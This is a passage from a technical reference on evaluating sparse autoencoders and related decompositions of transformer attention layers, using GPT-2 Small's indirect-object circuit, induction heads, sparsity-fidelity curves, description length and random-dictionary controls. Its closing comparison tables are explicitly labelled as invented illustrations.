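is the part of their joint loss increase that neither single-head splice detects. A large positive value could mean that the two heads share a unit or back each other up, and a negative value that their errors partly cancel. A layer with twelve heads has 66 such pairs, few enough to test them all, and the attributions in the decoder can suggest which larger groups are worth splicing together.

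## Tests on heads whose behaviour is known

The average loss over web text can hide damage to a rare behaviour. If a head matters on only one token in ten thousand, a loss increase of 0.7 nats on those tokens raises the average by 0.00007 nats.

Researchers test dictionaries on prompts that call for a specific behaviour, in models where they already know which heads produce it. They usually measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. When the model is confident, the logit difference changes more than the loss does. For example, if no other answer has significant probability, a fall in the logit difference from 3.3 to 2.3 cuts the odds in favour of the right answer from 27:1 to 10:1 but adds only 0.06 nats to the loss.

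### The indirect-object task

The best-known task of this kind is indirect object identification. GPT-2 Small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that are together mainly responsible for this behaviour. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9.

| Type | Heads | Role in the example |
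|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, just after the first "John", which word came before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the repeat with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry this signal to the final "to" and steer later heads away from "John" |
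| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Heads 0 and 7 of layer 9; heads 1, 2, 6 and 10 of layer 10; heads 2 and 9 of layer 11 | Copy "Mary" when the name movers fail |

Each group of heads passes on a known piece of information, so a failed test at one group shows roughly what the dictionary has lost there. For example, a dictionary that fails at the S-inhibition heads has probably lost information about which name is repeated.

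### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

Even on a known task, it is hard to say how well a dictionary ought to do. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, solve this by building a second dictionary by hand from labels. They describe each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object (IO), the repeated name or subject (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos). They then approximate a head's output $a$ as

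$$\hat a = \bar a + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}, \qquad u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO}=\text{Mary}] - \bar a.$$

The feature for "Mary" as indirect object is the average output on prompts where the name has that role, minus the average $\bar a$ over all prompts. Every activation uses exactly three features. The features were computed from 20,000 prompts, for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads.

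Two tests then apply to any dictionary, supervised or not. The sufficiency test splices in the reconstructions for a whole group of heads and divides the resulting logit difference by the clean one, which averages about 3.3. The necessity test does the reverse. It removes the reconstruction and leaves only the average activation plus the error, $\bar a + (a - \hat a)$. If the dictionary has captured everything relevant to the task, this should do as much damage as mean ablation. In symbols, with $\Delta$ for the average logit difference,

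$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{splice}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{error only}} - \Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{abl}}|}.$$

For example, suppose mean ablation of a group lowers the logit difference from 3.3 to 1.1, splicing gives 2.75, and keeping only the error gives 1.65. The sufficiency is 83% and the necessity is 75%. The sufficiency score has no ablation baseline, so a dictionary that always returned the average activation would score 33%. If sufficiency were measured from mean ablation, as loss recovered is, the dictionary in this example would score 75%.

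The average comes from indirect-object prompts rather than web text, so it keeps what all the prompts share, such as their grammar. Reproducing this shared information therefore does not improve a dictionary's score in the necessity test.

### Training on task prompts or on general text

Makelov and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each head and activation type, whereas Kissane and colleagues trained joint dictionaries. They trained one set of SAEs only on indirect-object prompts, with 1,024 features each. They trained the other set on 250 million activations from OpenWebText, with 8,192 features each, of which 20% to 90% were dead.

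Standard SAEs trained on the task preserved the model's ability to do it, but those trained on general text did not. Both versions of the paper show the scores only as bar charts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) call the task SAEs good in the conference version, whereas in the preprint they called them significantly worse than the supervised dictionaries, "but not catastrophically bad". The general-text SAEs do clearly worse in both versions.

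On web text, most of the general dictionaries had 2 to 12 active features and recovered 40% to 90% of the loss relative to mean ablation. Sparser dictionaries generally did better on the indirect-object tests, even when they recovered less of the loss on OpenWebText. Makelov and colleagues observed this in a small number of training runs and give no figures, but it is direct evidence that the dictionary with the lowest downstream loss can be the wrong choice for a given head.

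A harder test is whether the features separate the pieces of information the model uses. The experimenters change "Mary" to another name inside a head's output by removing one feature and adding another. They compare the model's next-token prediction with the one it makes when they copy in the true activation from a prompt with the new name. They also record how much of the reconstruction the edit removes, because a dictionary with a separate feature for every combination of names and order could pass by swapping one feature, even though the swap would overwrite the whole reconstruction.

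When each edit removed one feature and added another, standard SAEs trained on the task did markedly worse than the supervised dictionaries. Gated and especially TopK SAEs trained on the task were competitive, at least when the experimenters could pick the best features for each edit. Standard SAEs trained on general text did far worse. In the 2024 preprint, edits with these SAEs often required changing 32 or more features, which sometimes removed nearly the whole reconstruction. They did no better than SAEs trained on the task with their directions frozen at random initial values.

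### An important feature that training passes over

One of these experiments shows how squared error can lead a dictionary to ignore information that matters. The queries of head 10.0 contain both the indirect object and the subject, and ablating either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. But the supervised features for the indirect object have slightly larger norms, so learning them reduces squared error more than learning the features for the subject.

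Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on these queries with four dictionary sizes and four sparsity penalties. They counted a name as found if some feature picked it out with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of at least 0.5. At the best penalty, the SAEs found 81% to 85% of the names as indirect objects but only 5% to 10% as subjects. Making the dictionary eight times larger hardly helped. When the researchers shortened the indirect-object features, the SAEs found more of the subjects, which supports the explanation based on feature length.

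Unlike an error in a head output, an error in a query affects the downstream loss through the attention weights rather than through $W_O$. But the argument from length applies to any activation whose dictionary is trained with squared error.

### Joint dictionaries on the same circuit

Kissane and colleagues tested their own dictionaries, one for each layer of GPT-2 Small, on the indirect-object task. They spliced in one layer at a time and recorded the logit difference and the KL divergence. Set beside the web-text scores for the same dictionaries, the results look like this:

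| Layer | Loss recovered on web text | Logit difference on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | Falls noticeably |
| 1–6 | 78–90% | Roughly unchanged |
| 7–8 | 83%, 76% | Falls noticeably |
| 9–11 | 83–89% | Rises, with high KL divergence |

The web-text scores do not predict which layers pass. The dictionaries that pass, those for layers 1 to 6, recover 84.5% of the loss on average, and the six that fail recover 85.8%. Layer 0's dictionary has the best score, about 99%, but still damages the task. The missing 1% could be a substantial loss if zeroing the first layer does great harm. Layer 1's pass may not be informative, because that layer contains none of the 26 heads and even a poor dictionary there might do no harm to the task.

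The rise in layers 9 to 11 is another case where a better score does not mean a better reconstruction. Kissane and colleagues suspect that these dictionaries lack features for the negative name movers. Without those heads' contribution, the model favours the right name more strongly than usual. The splice would look like an improvement from the logit difference alone, but the KL divergence shows that the predictions have moved away from the original model's.

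They also spliced in all the layers that contain one type of head at once, so that later dictionaries received activations already altered by earlier ones. This preserved the model's performance for the layers with the previous token heads (2 and 4) and the induction heads (5 and 6), but not for those with the S-inhibition heads (7 and 8) or the name movers (9 to 11). The researchers concluded that they couldn't trace the complete circuit with these dictionaries. They suggest that the middle layers use general features such as "this is a repeated word", whereas the late layers need a separate feature for each name. Any one name is rare in web text, so learning a feature for it does little to reduce the training loss. This fits with the better results that Makelov and colleagues got by training on the task.

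The features were useful in layer 5, where the reconstruction was accurate. Kissane and colleagues kept the error term and deleted one feature at a time at the second occurrence of the repeated name. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average when deleted. Deleting the error term had a minor effect by comparison. All three were active on repeated words and depended on whether the first occurrence came before or after "and".

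This suggested how the model represents the position of the repeated name, a question the 2022 analysis had left open. To test the idea without the dictionary, the researchers copied the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at that position from a heavily altered prompt into the original run. The altered prompt had different names and extra text both at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of the logit difference, relative to zero ablation. When the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside", it retained 43%. Five other replacements gave between 29% and 68%.

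They also followed the signal one step further, through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the attention scores of name mover 9.9. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in these scores over 100 prompts. The terms that included a reconstruction error together explained about 15%. The error was therefore small enough for the features to be a useful explanation, but it was not negligible.

### Induction heads

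GPT-2 Small has several induction heads that seem to do the same job, including two in the same layer, 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues noticed that many of the ten features most attributed to head 5.1 were active only when at least two words in a row had occurred before. They guessed that this head needs a long match, while head 5.5 needs only one matching word.

They checked this by measuring each head's attention to the token that would continue the repetition. On random repeated tokens, head 5.1 gave that token an average weight below 0.3 after a one-token match and above 0.7 after longer matches. Head 5.5's average weight was already 0.7 after a one-token match. On real text with long matches, the researchers replaced an earlier token so that only one token still matched. The average weight fell from 0.55 to 0.05 for head 5.1 but stayed at 0.43 for head 5.5.

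The dictionary for this layer recovers 85% of the loss, which was enough for its features to suggest a correct distinction between two heads. The confirmation used only the heads' attention weights, so it supports the distinction but doesn't measure how much of either head's output the dictionary reconstructs.

A test in GELU-2L comes closer to connecting a known head, induction head 1.6, with downstream loss. When Kissane and colleagues deleted the "board" feature described earlier, 82% of the resulting loss increase came from tokens where "board" was the correct prediction. They then took the 586 features with at least 60% of their decoder attribution in this head and checked whether each was active when induction predicted its word. 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 features with little attribution to the head. So the dictionary contains many features for what the head is known to do,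 but we can't tell from the count which words have no feature.

### Identifying heads from a single code

If the aim is only to find out which heads take part in a task, a very crude reconstruction may be enough. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, reduce each head's output on a prompt to a single whole number. They proceed in four steps:

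1. They collect prompts that require the behaviour and similar prompts that have no right answer. For the indirect-object task, the second kind replaces the repeated name with a third one.
2. They average each head's output over all positions in the prompt and train one small SAE, with 200 features, on only ten prompts.
3. For each head and prompt, they keep the number of the most active feature and discard its strength and all the other features.
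4. They score each head by the share of its codes that occur only on prompts requiring the behaviour. A head that uses codes 3, 8 and 15 on those prompts, and 3 and 22 on the others, scores two out of four.

One of 200 codes carries at most 7.6 bits, and the averaging has already removed any record of where in the prompt the head acted. The model is unlikely to work on outputs rebuilt from these codes, but the scores still separated the heads in the known circuit from the rest better than three established methods did. This held on three tasks: the indirect-object task, choosing a later year than the one given, and completing the documentation of a Python function. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen circuit head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. When O'Neill and Bui scored connections between heads instead of single heads,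 one of those methods, ACDC, did better on the Python task.

The method also found the negative name movers, which other automatic methods had struggled to find and which Kissane and colleagues suspect their late-layer dictionaries miss. The comparison is not quite fair, because O'Neill and Bui trained on the task itself, but the two results are compatible. A change of code shows that a head's output differs between the two kinds of prompt. The dictionary may still reproduce too little of that output for the rest of the model to use, which is what a splice tests.

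A head's codes can differ between the two sets of prompts even if the head does not affect the prediction. For example, the head could respond to a repeated name without any later component using its output. A high score for identifying heads therefore cannot replace ablation, and it is not evidence of low reconstruction error.

### Few tasks, inherited labels and small models

These tests cover only a few behaviours, most of them in short sentences built from templates. Makelov and colleagues tried two more. In the first, they edited the outputs of seven heads that GPT-2 Small uses to choose a later year. Swapping as few as two features gave the intended prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without any edit. The SAEs were again specific to the task. In the second, they edited the residual stream of a 33-million-parameter model of children's stories, using TopK SAEs trained on general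 text. Changing up to eight features didn't achieve the full effect of changing the supervised features.

The benchmark also depends on what people already believe about the circuit. In the templates that Makelov and colleagues used, "and" always joins the two names. Their position attribute therefore cannot distinguish "first name in the sentence" from "name before 'and'", and Kissane and colleagues found evidence that the model relies largely on the second. A supervised dictionary can thus score well with a slightly wrong label. In O'Neill and Bui's test, a head that takes part in the circuit counts as a false positive if the earlier analysis overlooked it.

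A dictionary may also represent the same information differently but just as usefully, for example with one feature for a name's gender and another for the name itself. The splicing and editing tests allow for this because they do not require the features to match the labels. However, experimenters still decide which edits to try based on the attributes they chose.

*SAGE* (2024) extends the approach to large SAEs, evaluating them against supervised dictionaries whose features it fits by least squares. Least squares is safer than averaging when the attributes are correlated. If Mary usually came first in the prompts, the average for her name would include part of the signal for position, and a joint regression can separate the two. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, instead combine seven measures of interpretability, feature separation and practical usefulness, because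 they doubt that the usual proxy measures are a good guide to practical performance. Such a benchmark can compare dictionaries without a known circuit, but testing a head against a supervised dictionary requires knowing what the head does.

Knowledge of what individual heads do is most detailed for GPT-2 Small, which has about 100 million parameters. The Gemma and Llama models with attention dictionaries have billions. A comparable test on those models would first need an equally careful account of some of their heads, ideally from experiments that do not use the dictionaries being tested.

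## Reporting sparsity and fidelity when decompositions are compared

Papers usually summarise a dictionary by its L0 and one measure of fidelity. Two dictionaries are easy to rank on these numbers only if one is both sparser and more faithful. Suppose one uses 20 features per token and raises the loss by 0.011 nats, and another uses 60 and raises it by 0.0085. The second dictionary's lower loss could come from a better method or from the extra features.

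Which method has the lower error can also depend on the sparsity level. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained two models to predict what an attention layer does. One learned its features together with the way attention moves them, and the other was limited to features from an SAE. The SAE-based model had somewhat lower squared error when very few features were active, but its error was comparable or substantially higher at all other sparsity levels.

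In another experiment, they trained a wide layer with many heads to imitate an attention layer. They found the method hard to improve, partly because there were many possible loss functions and settings and "no clear quantitative metric for comparing these". They were comparing variants of a single method, and it is even harder to compare methods that use different kinds of units.

### Matching on sparsity or on loss

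A fairer comparison trains each method at several sparsity levels and compares the whole sparsity-fidelity curves. One can then compare loss increase at the same L0, or L0 at the same loss increase. Both comparisons need interpolation, because trained dictionaries rarely match exactly in L0 or loss increase.

At layer 6 of Gemma-7B, for example, the Gated dictionary with 16.4 active features and the standard one with 54.6 both raise the loss by about 0.027 nats. Comparing the two types at equal L0 requires a second standard dictionary, which has 15.4 active features and raises the loss by 0.0563 nats. Linear interpolation between the two standard dictionaries on logarithmic axes gives an increase of 0.0543 nats at 16.4 features, about twice that of the Gated dictionary.

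The type of interpolation hardly matters here because 16.4 is close to 15.4. At 30 features, however, the same line gives 0.038 nats, while a straight line on ordinary axes gives 0.045. An uncertainty that large could hide a real difference between methods, so the sparsity levels should be closer together, perhaps a factor of 1.5 apart. Extrapolating beyond the last trained dictionary is even riskier. Logarithmic axes also can't show the change in loss where splicing lowers it, because the change is negative, but KL divergence is never negative and still works there.

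*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) has a good training plan for comparing decompositions. It compares five SAE architectures at six sparsity levels on each of three language models. All 90 dictionaries reconstruct the residual stream, have 16,384 features and use the same training text. But each combination has only one dictionary, so the design cannot distinguish a small advantage of one architecture from a lucky training run.

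To measure that luck, one has to train every dictionary on the curve again with each random seed, interpolate each curve separately and see how much the difference between methods varies. If three seeds give differences of 0.0010, 0.0014 and 0.0018 nats, the average is 0.0014, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0004 to 0.0024. Five seeds with the same spread would narrow it to 0.0009–0.0019. Both methods should also run on the same evaluation text, because the effects of difficult passages on the two losses then partly cancel in the difference.

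Tuning can bias the curves too. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) defines the ideal curve as the smallest L0 with which an SAE of a given class can keep the squared error below a chosen limit. A trained SAE can at best match this curve. A badly chosen learning rate can therefore make a good method look weak, so it is unfair to compare the best of twenty runs of a new method with a single run of an old one.

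### L0 has no common unit

Matching on L0 assumes that one active feature means the same thing in both methods. That is reasonable for two SAEs of equal width trained on the same activations, but not for decompositions with different units. One way to see this is to count the bits needed to name the $k$ active units out of $m$:

$$\log_2 \binom{m}{k}.$$

The table applies this formula to four decompositions. Its last column adds 7 bits for the strength of each active unit, which is the precision that *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) assumes for GPT-2.

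| Decomposition | Active units | Bits to name them | Bits with strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary for a layer | 20 of 24,576 | 231 | 371 |
| Twelve dictionaries, one per head | 5 of 2,048 in each | 577 | 997 |
| Lorsa for Pythia-160M | 64 of 6,144 | 509 | 957 |
| SAE with as many parameters as Lorsa | 64 of 12,288 | 573 | 1,021 |

Reporting "5 active features" for the head dictionaries and "20" for the layer dictionary would make the head dictionaries look four times as sparse. Together, the head dictionaries use 60 features per token, and identifying them takes two and a half times as many bits as identifying the layer dictionary's 20. Both decompositions have 24,576 features in total. Choosing any 60 of them freely would take 603 bits, and restricting the choice to five per head reduces this by only 26 bits. The last two rows have the same L0 and the same number of parameters,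 but differ by 64 bits, one for each active unit, because the SAE has twice as many units to choose from.

Comparing one dictionary with several also requires combining the errors of the separate dictionaries. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the value vectors of two layers together and compared it with two single-layer SAEs. For the single-layer SAEs, they added the two L0s, and divided the sum of the two normalised errors by $\sqrt{2}$. By this count, the joint SAE needed roughly half the L0 at equal error, which they take as evidence that features extend across layers. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ is correct if both layers' activations have the same typical length and each error is a squared error divided by that length. If each error is an FVU, the two should be averaged instead. Two FVUs of 0.20 average to 0.20, but dividing their sum by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 0.28, which makes the single-layer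 SAEs look worse than they are. Without a definition of the normalised error, readers can't tell whether this affects the result.

### Active features per head

A layer's L0 does not show how many features describe each head, which matters to anyone studying a single head. If a joint dictionary has 20 active features, every head could use all 20, or each feature could belong to only one head, for an average of 1.7 per head across the twelve heads. The twelve head dictionaries use 5 features per head, so they could be more or less sparse per head than the joint dictionary.

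One possible count, proposed here, includes a feature only if it contributes enough to what the head writes into the residual stream. Let $s_h$ be the root-mean-square length of $W^h_O(z^h - \bar z^h)$, the head's projected output minus its mean. Then

$$N_h(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\;\#\left\{k : f_k\,\|W^h_O d_k^h\|_2 \ge \tau\, s_h\right\}$$

is the average number of features whose contribution to head $h$ is at least a fraction $\tau$ of that length.

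The threshold $\tau$ has no natural value. Suppose a feature contributes 0.9 to one head and 0.13 to each of the other eleven, and $s_h$ is 1 for all of them. The feature counts in twelve heads at $\tau = 0.1$ but only one at $\tau = 0.2$. The count can also miss small contributions that add up. Ten features that each contribute 0.09 in the same direction sum to a vector of length 0.9, but none of them counts at $\tau = 0.1$. Reporting the count at two thresholds, such as 1% and 10%, at least shows whether a ranking depends on $\tau$.

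Lorsa units have no slices in the original heads' coordinates, so the formula does not apply to them directly. One would first have to divide each unit's output among the original heads, as He and colleagues do, and each head's share depends on the method of division.

A similar problem affects an experiment by Jermyn and colleagues on attention superposition. Their multitoken transcoders predict a layer's output from its input, and each feature moves information with its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to one head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times the L0 to reach the same squared error. This supports the idea that attention features extend over several heads, but L0 counts a feature that mixes heads the same as a simpler feature that uses only one.

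### Description length as an alternative

Instead of counting units, Ayonrinde and colleagues count the bits it takes to communicate an activation through the dictionary. They first set a tolerance, either for the reconstruction error or for the loss increase, and train dictionaries of different widths and sparsities that stay within it. Then they round the coefficients more and more coarsely until the error passes the tolerance. With the rounded coefficients, the description length per activation is

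$$\text{DL} = -\sum_i \sum_\alpha p^i_\alpha \log_2 p^i_\alpha,$$

where $p^i_\alpha$ is how often feature $i$ takes the rounded value $\alpha$, including zero. The preferred dictionary is the one with the shortest description.

A simpler upper bound is $L_0\,(B + \log_2 m)$, with $B$ bits for each coefficient. For an SAE on GPT-2's residual stream with 65 of 25,000 features active and $B = 7$, it gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 coordinates of the activation at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary has one feature for every possible 128-token text. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but their bound gives about 2,006, still more than the SAE's total. These comparisons slightly favor the SAE because it explains only 93% of the variance.

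Minimising L0 can add features that increase description length. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10% of tokens, and both together on 1%. A dictionary can represent the overlap by activating both features, or it can add a third feature for "A and B" that replaces them there. The third feature lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If A and B instead occur together on 8% of tokens, the third feature lowers both L0, to 0.12, and the description length, to 0.685 bits.

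Description length, measured in bits, also allows comparisons between units of different sizes. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the activations of DINOv3, an image model, into blocks of several directions that become active together. Reconstruction error alone would favour large blocks. All three block methods gave shorter descriptions than dictionaries of single directions, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions.

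Dictionaries that group directions into blocks may suit attention layers, because Jermyn and colleagues often saw several induction features that used almost the same mixture of heads but moved different information. If 5 of 6,144 four-dimensional blocks are active, the L0 is 5 when counting blocks and 20 when counting coefficients. Identifying the active blocks takes 56 bits and the 20 signed coefficients take 160, for a total of 216 bits. Encoding 20 single features from a dictionary with the same number of directions takes 371 bits.

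One choice in calculating description length is whether to include the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues include it in principle but ignore it for large datasets, while Mencattini and colleagues assume the sender and receiver already share it. For GPT-2 Small, the layer dictionary in the table has about 18.9 million decoder weights, and the twelve head dictionaries have about 1.6 million together. At 7 bits per weight, spread over 128,000 tokens, these weights add 1,032 bits per token for the layer dictionary and 86 for the head dictionaries. This brings the totals to 1,403 and 1,083 bits, which reverses their ranking. Spread over a billion tokens, the dictionaries add almost nothing.

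Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the full procedure only on images of handwritten digits, where it selected features resembling pen strokes rather than tiny fragments or memorised digits. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) credits description length with solving the problems of unwanted feature splitting, choosing a width and finding a unique explanation. This claim seems premature for language models. The paper also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to ensure that the features causally affect the model's later behaviour, so even a dictionary with a short description needs a splicing test.

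### Principal components and random dictionaries

L0 and bits don't measure whether the features mean anything. Suppose two perpendicular features of length one always occur together and a dictionary may use only one feature per token. A single direction halfway between them reconstructs their sum perfectly, while a dictionary with a separate direction for each feature loses half of the sum's squared length. Mencattini and colleagues prove, in a more general setting, that requiring features to represent single concepts can never improve the best achievable sparsity-fidelity curve and can make it worse. A joint attention dictionary could gain in the same way by merging the outputs of two heads that are usually active together. Control dictionaries cannot detect every such merger, but they show how much of a score is easy to get.

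Principal components are the simplest control. They give the smallest squared error that any fixed set of $k$ directions can achieve, so they show how low the error can get without choosing different features for each token. Comparisons usually set $k$ equal to the dictionary's L0. This favors the dictionary, because it needs extra bits to identify its active features and principal components don't. The layer dictionary's 371 bits could encode 46 components at 8 bits each, including the sign. Both versions take little compute. If a dictionary beats 20 components but not 46, its advantage comes from leaving out the bits needed to identify its features.

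Wang and colleagues' truncation experiment comes close to such a control, but they kept about 1,600 directions. Their dictionaries use 50 features per token, so a fair control would measure the loss with only 50 directions kept.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests random dictionaries. In one control, the decoder's directions stay fixed at their random initial values while the rest is trained. In another, the encoder's directions stay random. A third, the soft-frozen decoder, lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or above. The table shows the explained variance (one minus the FVU) for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features. For the two fully frozen controls, it shows the result from whichever initialisation worked better.

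| Dictionary | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.805 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.699 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.426 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.424 |

The results do not support the researchers' claim that their baselines match trained SAEs on reconstruction. At the Gemma layer, the soft-frozen dictionary leaves 45% more variance unexplained than the trained one. Trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons across the researchers' models and layers. The claim of a match is better supported on the other tests, where trained SAEs were significantly better in only 21 of 30 comparisons at identifying concepts from a single feature, and in 20 of 30 at editing facts.

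The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting point, far more than chance in 2,304 dimensions. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control. It explains 57% of the variance at the Gemma layer, so a trained dictionary that explained 60% there with the same L0 would have gained little from learning its directions.

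A dictionary can also explain much of the variance without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were common, which is consistent with the trouble that attention dictionaries had with individual names on the indirect-object task.

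An untrained language model provides a different kind of control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had randomised. In many settings, explained variance and cosine similarity were close to those for the trained models. Some of what a dictionary reconstructs may therefore come from the statistics of the text or the architecture rather than from anything the model learned. Loss recovered is not informative in this comparison, because a randomised model predicts badly with or without a dictionary spliced in.

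Both studies used the residual stream, so such controls have yet to be scored at attention layers. The choice of random directions could matter more there. At the Gemma layer, drawing the frozen decoder's directions from the activations' covariance raised the explained variance from 43% to 57%. Attention outputs occupy fewer effective dimensions than the residual stream, so uniformly random directions would probably have even more of their length outside the dimensions that the activations mainly occupy. A control for an attention dictionary should use the covariance of $z$ or $o$, whichever the dictionary reconstructs.

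Korznikov and colleagues took their concept and editing tests from SAEBench, again for residual-stream dictionaries. The same tests would be harder to interpret at an attention layer. If the layer does not move information about a text's language, no feature of a faithful dictionary for its output can identify the language. An SAEBench score for an attention-output dictionary should therefore appear beside the score of the original activation, so that readers can see how much of the tested information the activation contained.

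### Equal resources, different tasks

For Pythia-160M, each Lorsa layer has 18 million parameters, eight times as many as the attention layer it replaces. An SAE can match the Lorsa layer in parameters or in units but not in both, so a comparison should state both numbers, along with the computing time. The training text and its length should also match. He et al. sampled from 800 million tokens for each model, but used texts of 256 tokens for Pythia and 1,024 for Llama.

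A common site for measuring error is easier to arrange. Researchers can measure the error of dictionaries for $z$ and for $o$ after the output projection, on the same tokens, and use the same ablation as the baseline for both. Even then, the methods may be solving different tasks.

| Method | Receives | Has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on $z$ or $o$ | The vector itself | The same vector |
| Multitoken transcoder | The layer's input at all positions and the original attention patterns | The attention output |
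| Lorsa | The layer's input at all positions | The attention output, using attention patterns of its own |

(Multitoken transcoders can also predict the residual stream after the whole layer, which adds the MLP's work to the task.)

Description length is not a fair way to compare SAEs with Lorsa. Someone who already had the layer's input could compute Lorsa's active units and their strengths without receiving any bits, but would need $z$ or $o$ to compute an SAE's code. It is better to rank methods within each task and show results from the other tasks for reference.

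A comparison should report interpretability scores in a separate column, because they may not follow reconstruction error. When He and colleagues had a language model explain Lorsa heads and SAE features in Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with 15 ties. Chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 24 tests, so some of the differences are probably real, but neither method was better overall.

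### A specimen comparison

The format below is this reference's proposal, not an established standard. All results in the two tables are invented. They describe one attention layer with twelve heads, where mean ablation raises the loss by 0.050 nats. The intervals come from five seeds. "Weakest head" is the lowest loss-recovered value among the twelve heads.

| Decomposition | L0 | Bits per token | Features per head, 1% / 10% threshold | FVU of $o$ | Loss increase (nats) | Loss recovered | Weakest head |
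|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint dictionary | 20 | 371 | 8.0 / 2.0 | 0.16 | 0.0110 ± 0.0006 | 78% | 20% |
| Twelve head dictionaries | 60 | 997 | 4.8 / 3.0 | 0.19 | 0.0085 ± 0.0007 | 83% | 64% |
| 20 principal components | 20 | 160 | – | 0.55 | 0.0310 | 38% | – |
| 46 principal components | 46 | 368 | – | 0.40 | 0.0240 | 52% | – |
| Frozen random decoder | 20 | 371 | – | 0.42 | 0.0260 ± 0.0010 | 48% | – |

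The joint dictionary has the lower L0, the shorter description and the lower FVU, but the head dictionaries increase the loss less and reconstruct the weakest head far better. On the number of features per head, the head dictionaries do better at the 1% threshold and the joint dictionary does better at 10%. Both methods clearly beat the controls.

These are still single points on two curves. Suppose that training the joint dictionary at L0 values of 10, 20, 40 and 80 gives loss increases of 0.0160, 0.0110, 0.0076 and 0.0052 nats, and that its features per head grow in proportion to L0. Interpolating on logarithmic axes then gives a second table:

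| Matched quantity | Joint dictionary | Head dictionaries | Smaller loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 of 60 | 0.0061 | 0.0085 | Joint |
| 997 bits per token | 0.0062 | 0.0085 | Joint |
| 4.8 features per head (1% threshold) | 0.0145 | 0.0085 | Head |
| 3.0 features per head (10% threshold) | 0.0089 | 0.0085 | Undecided |

The head dictionaries do better in the first table because they use three times as many features, since the joint dictionary does better when it may use as many. Matching the features per head at the 1% threshold reverses the result again, and at 10% the difference is smaller than the uncertainty from the seeds. Because the choice of which quantity to match can change which method does better, researchers should make it before they see the results. For a short description of the whole layer, they would match the bits per token. For a study of one head, they would match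 the number of features in that head and report the loss from splicing that head alone instead of the layer's loss increase.
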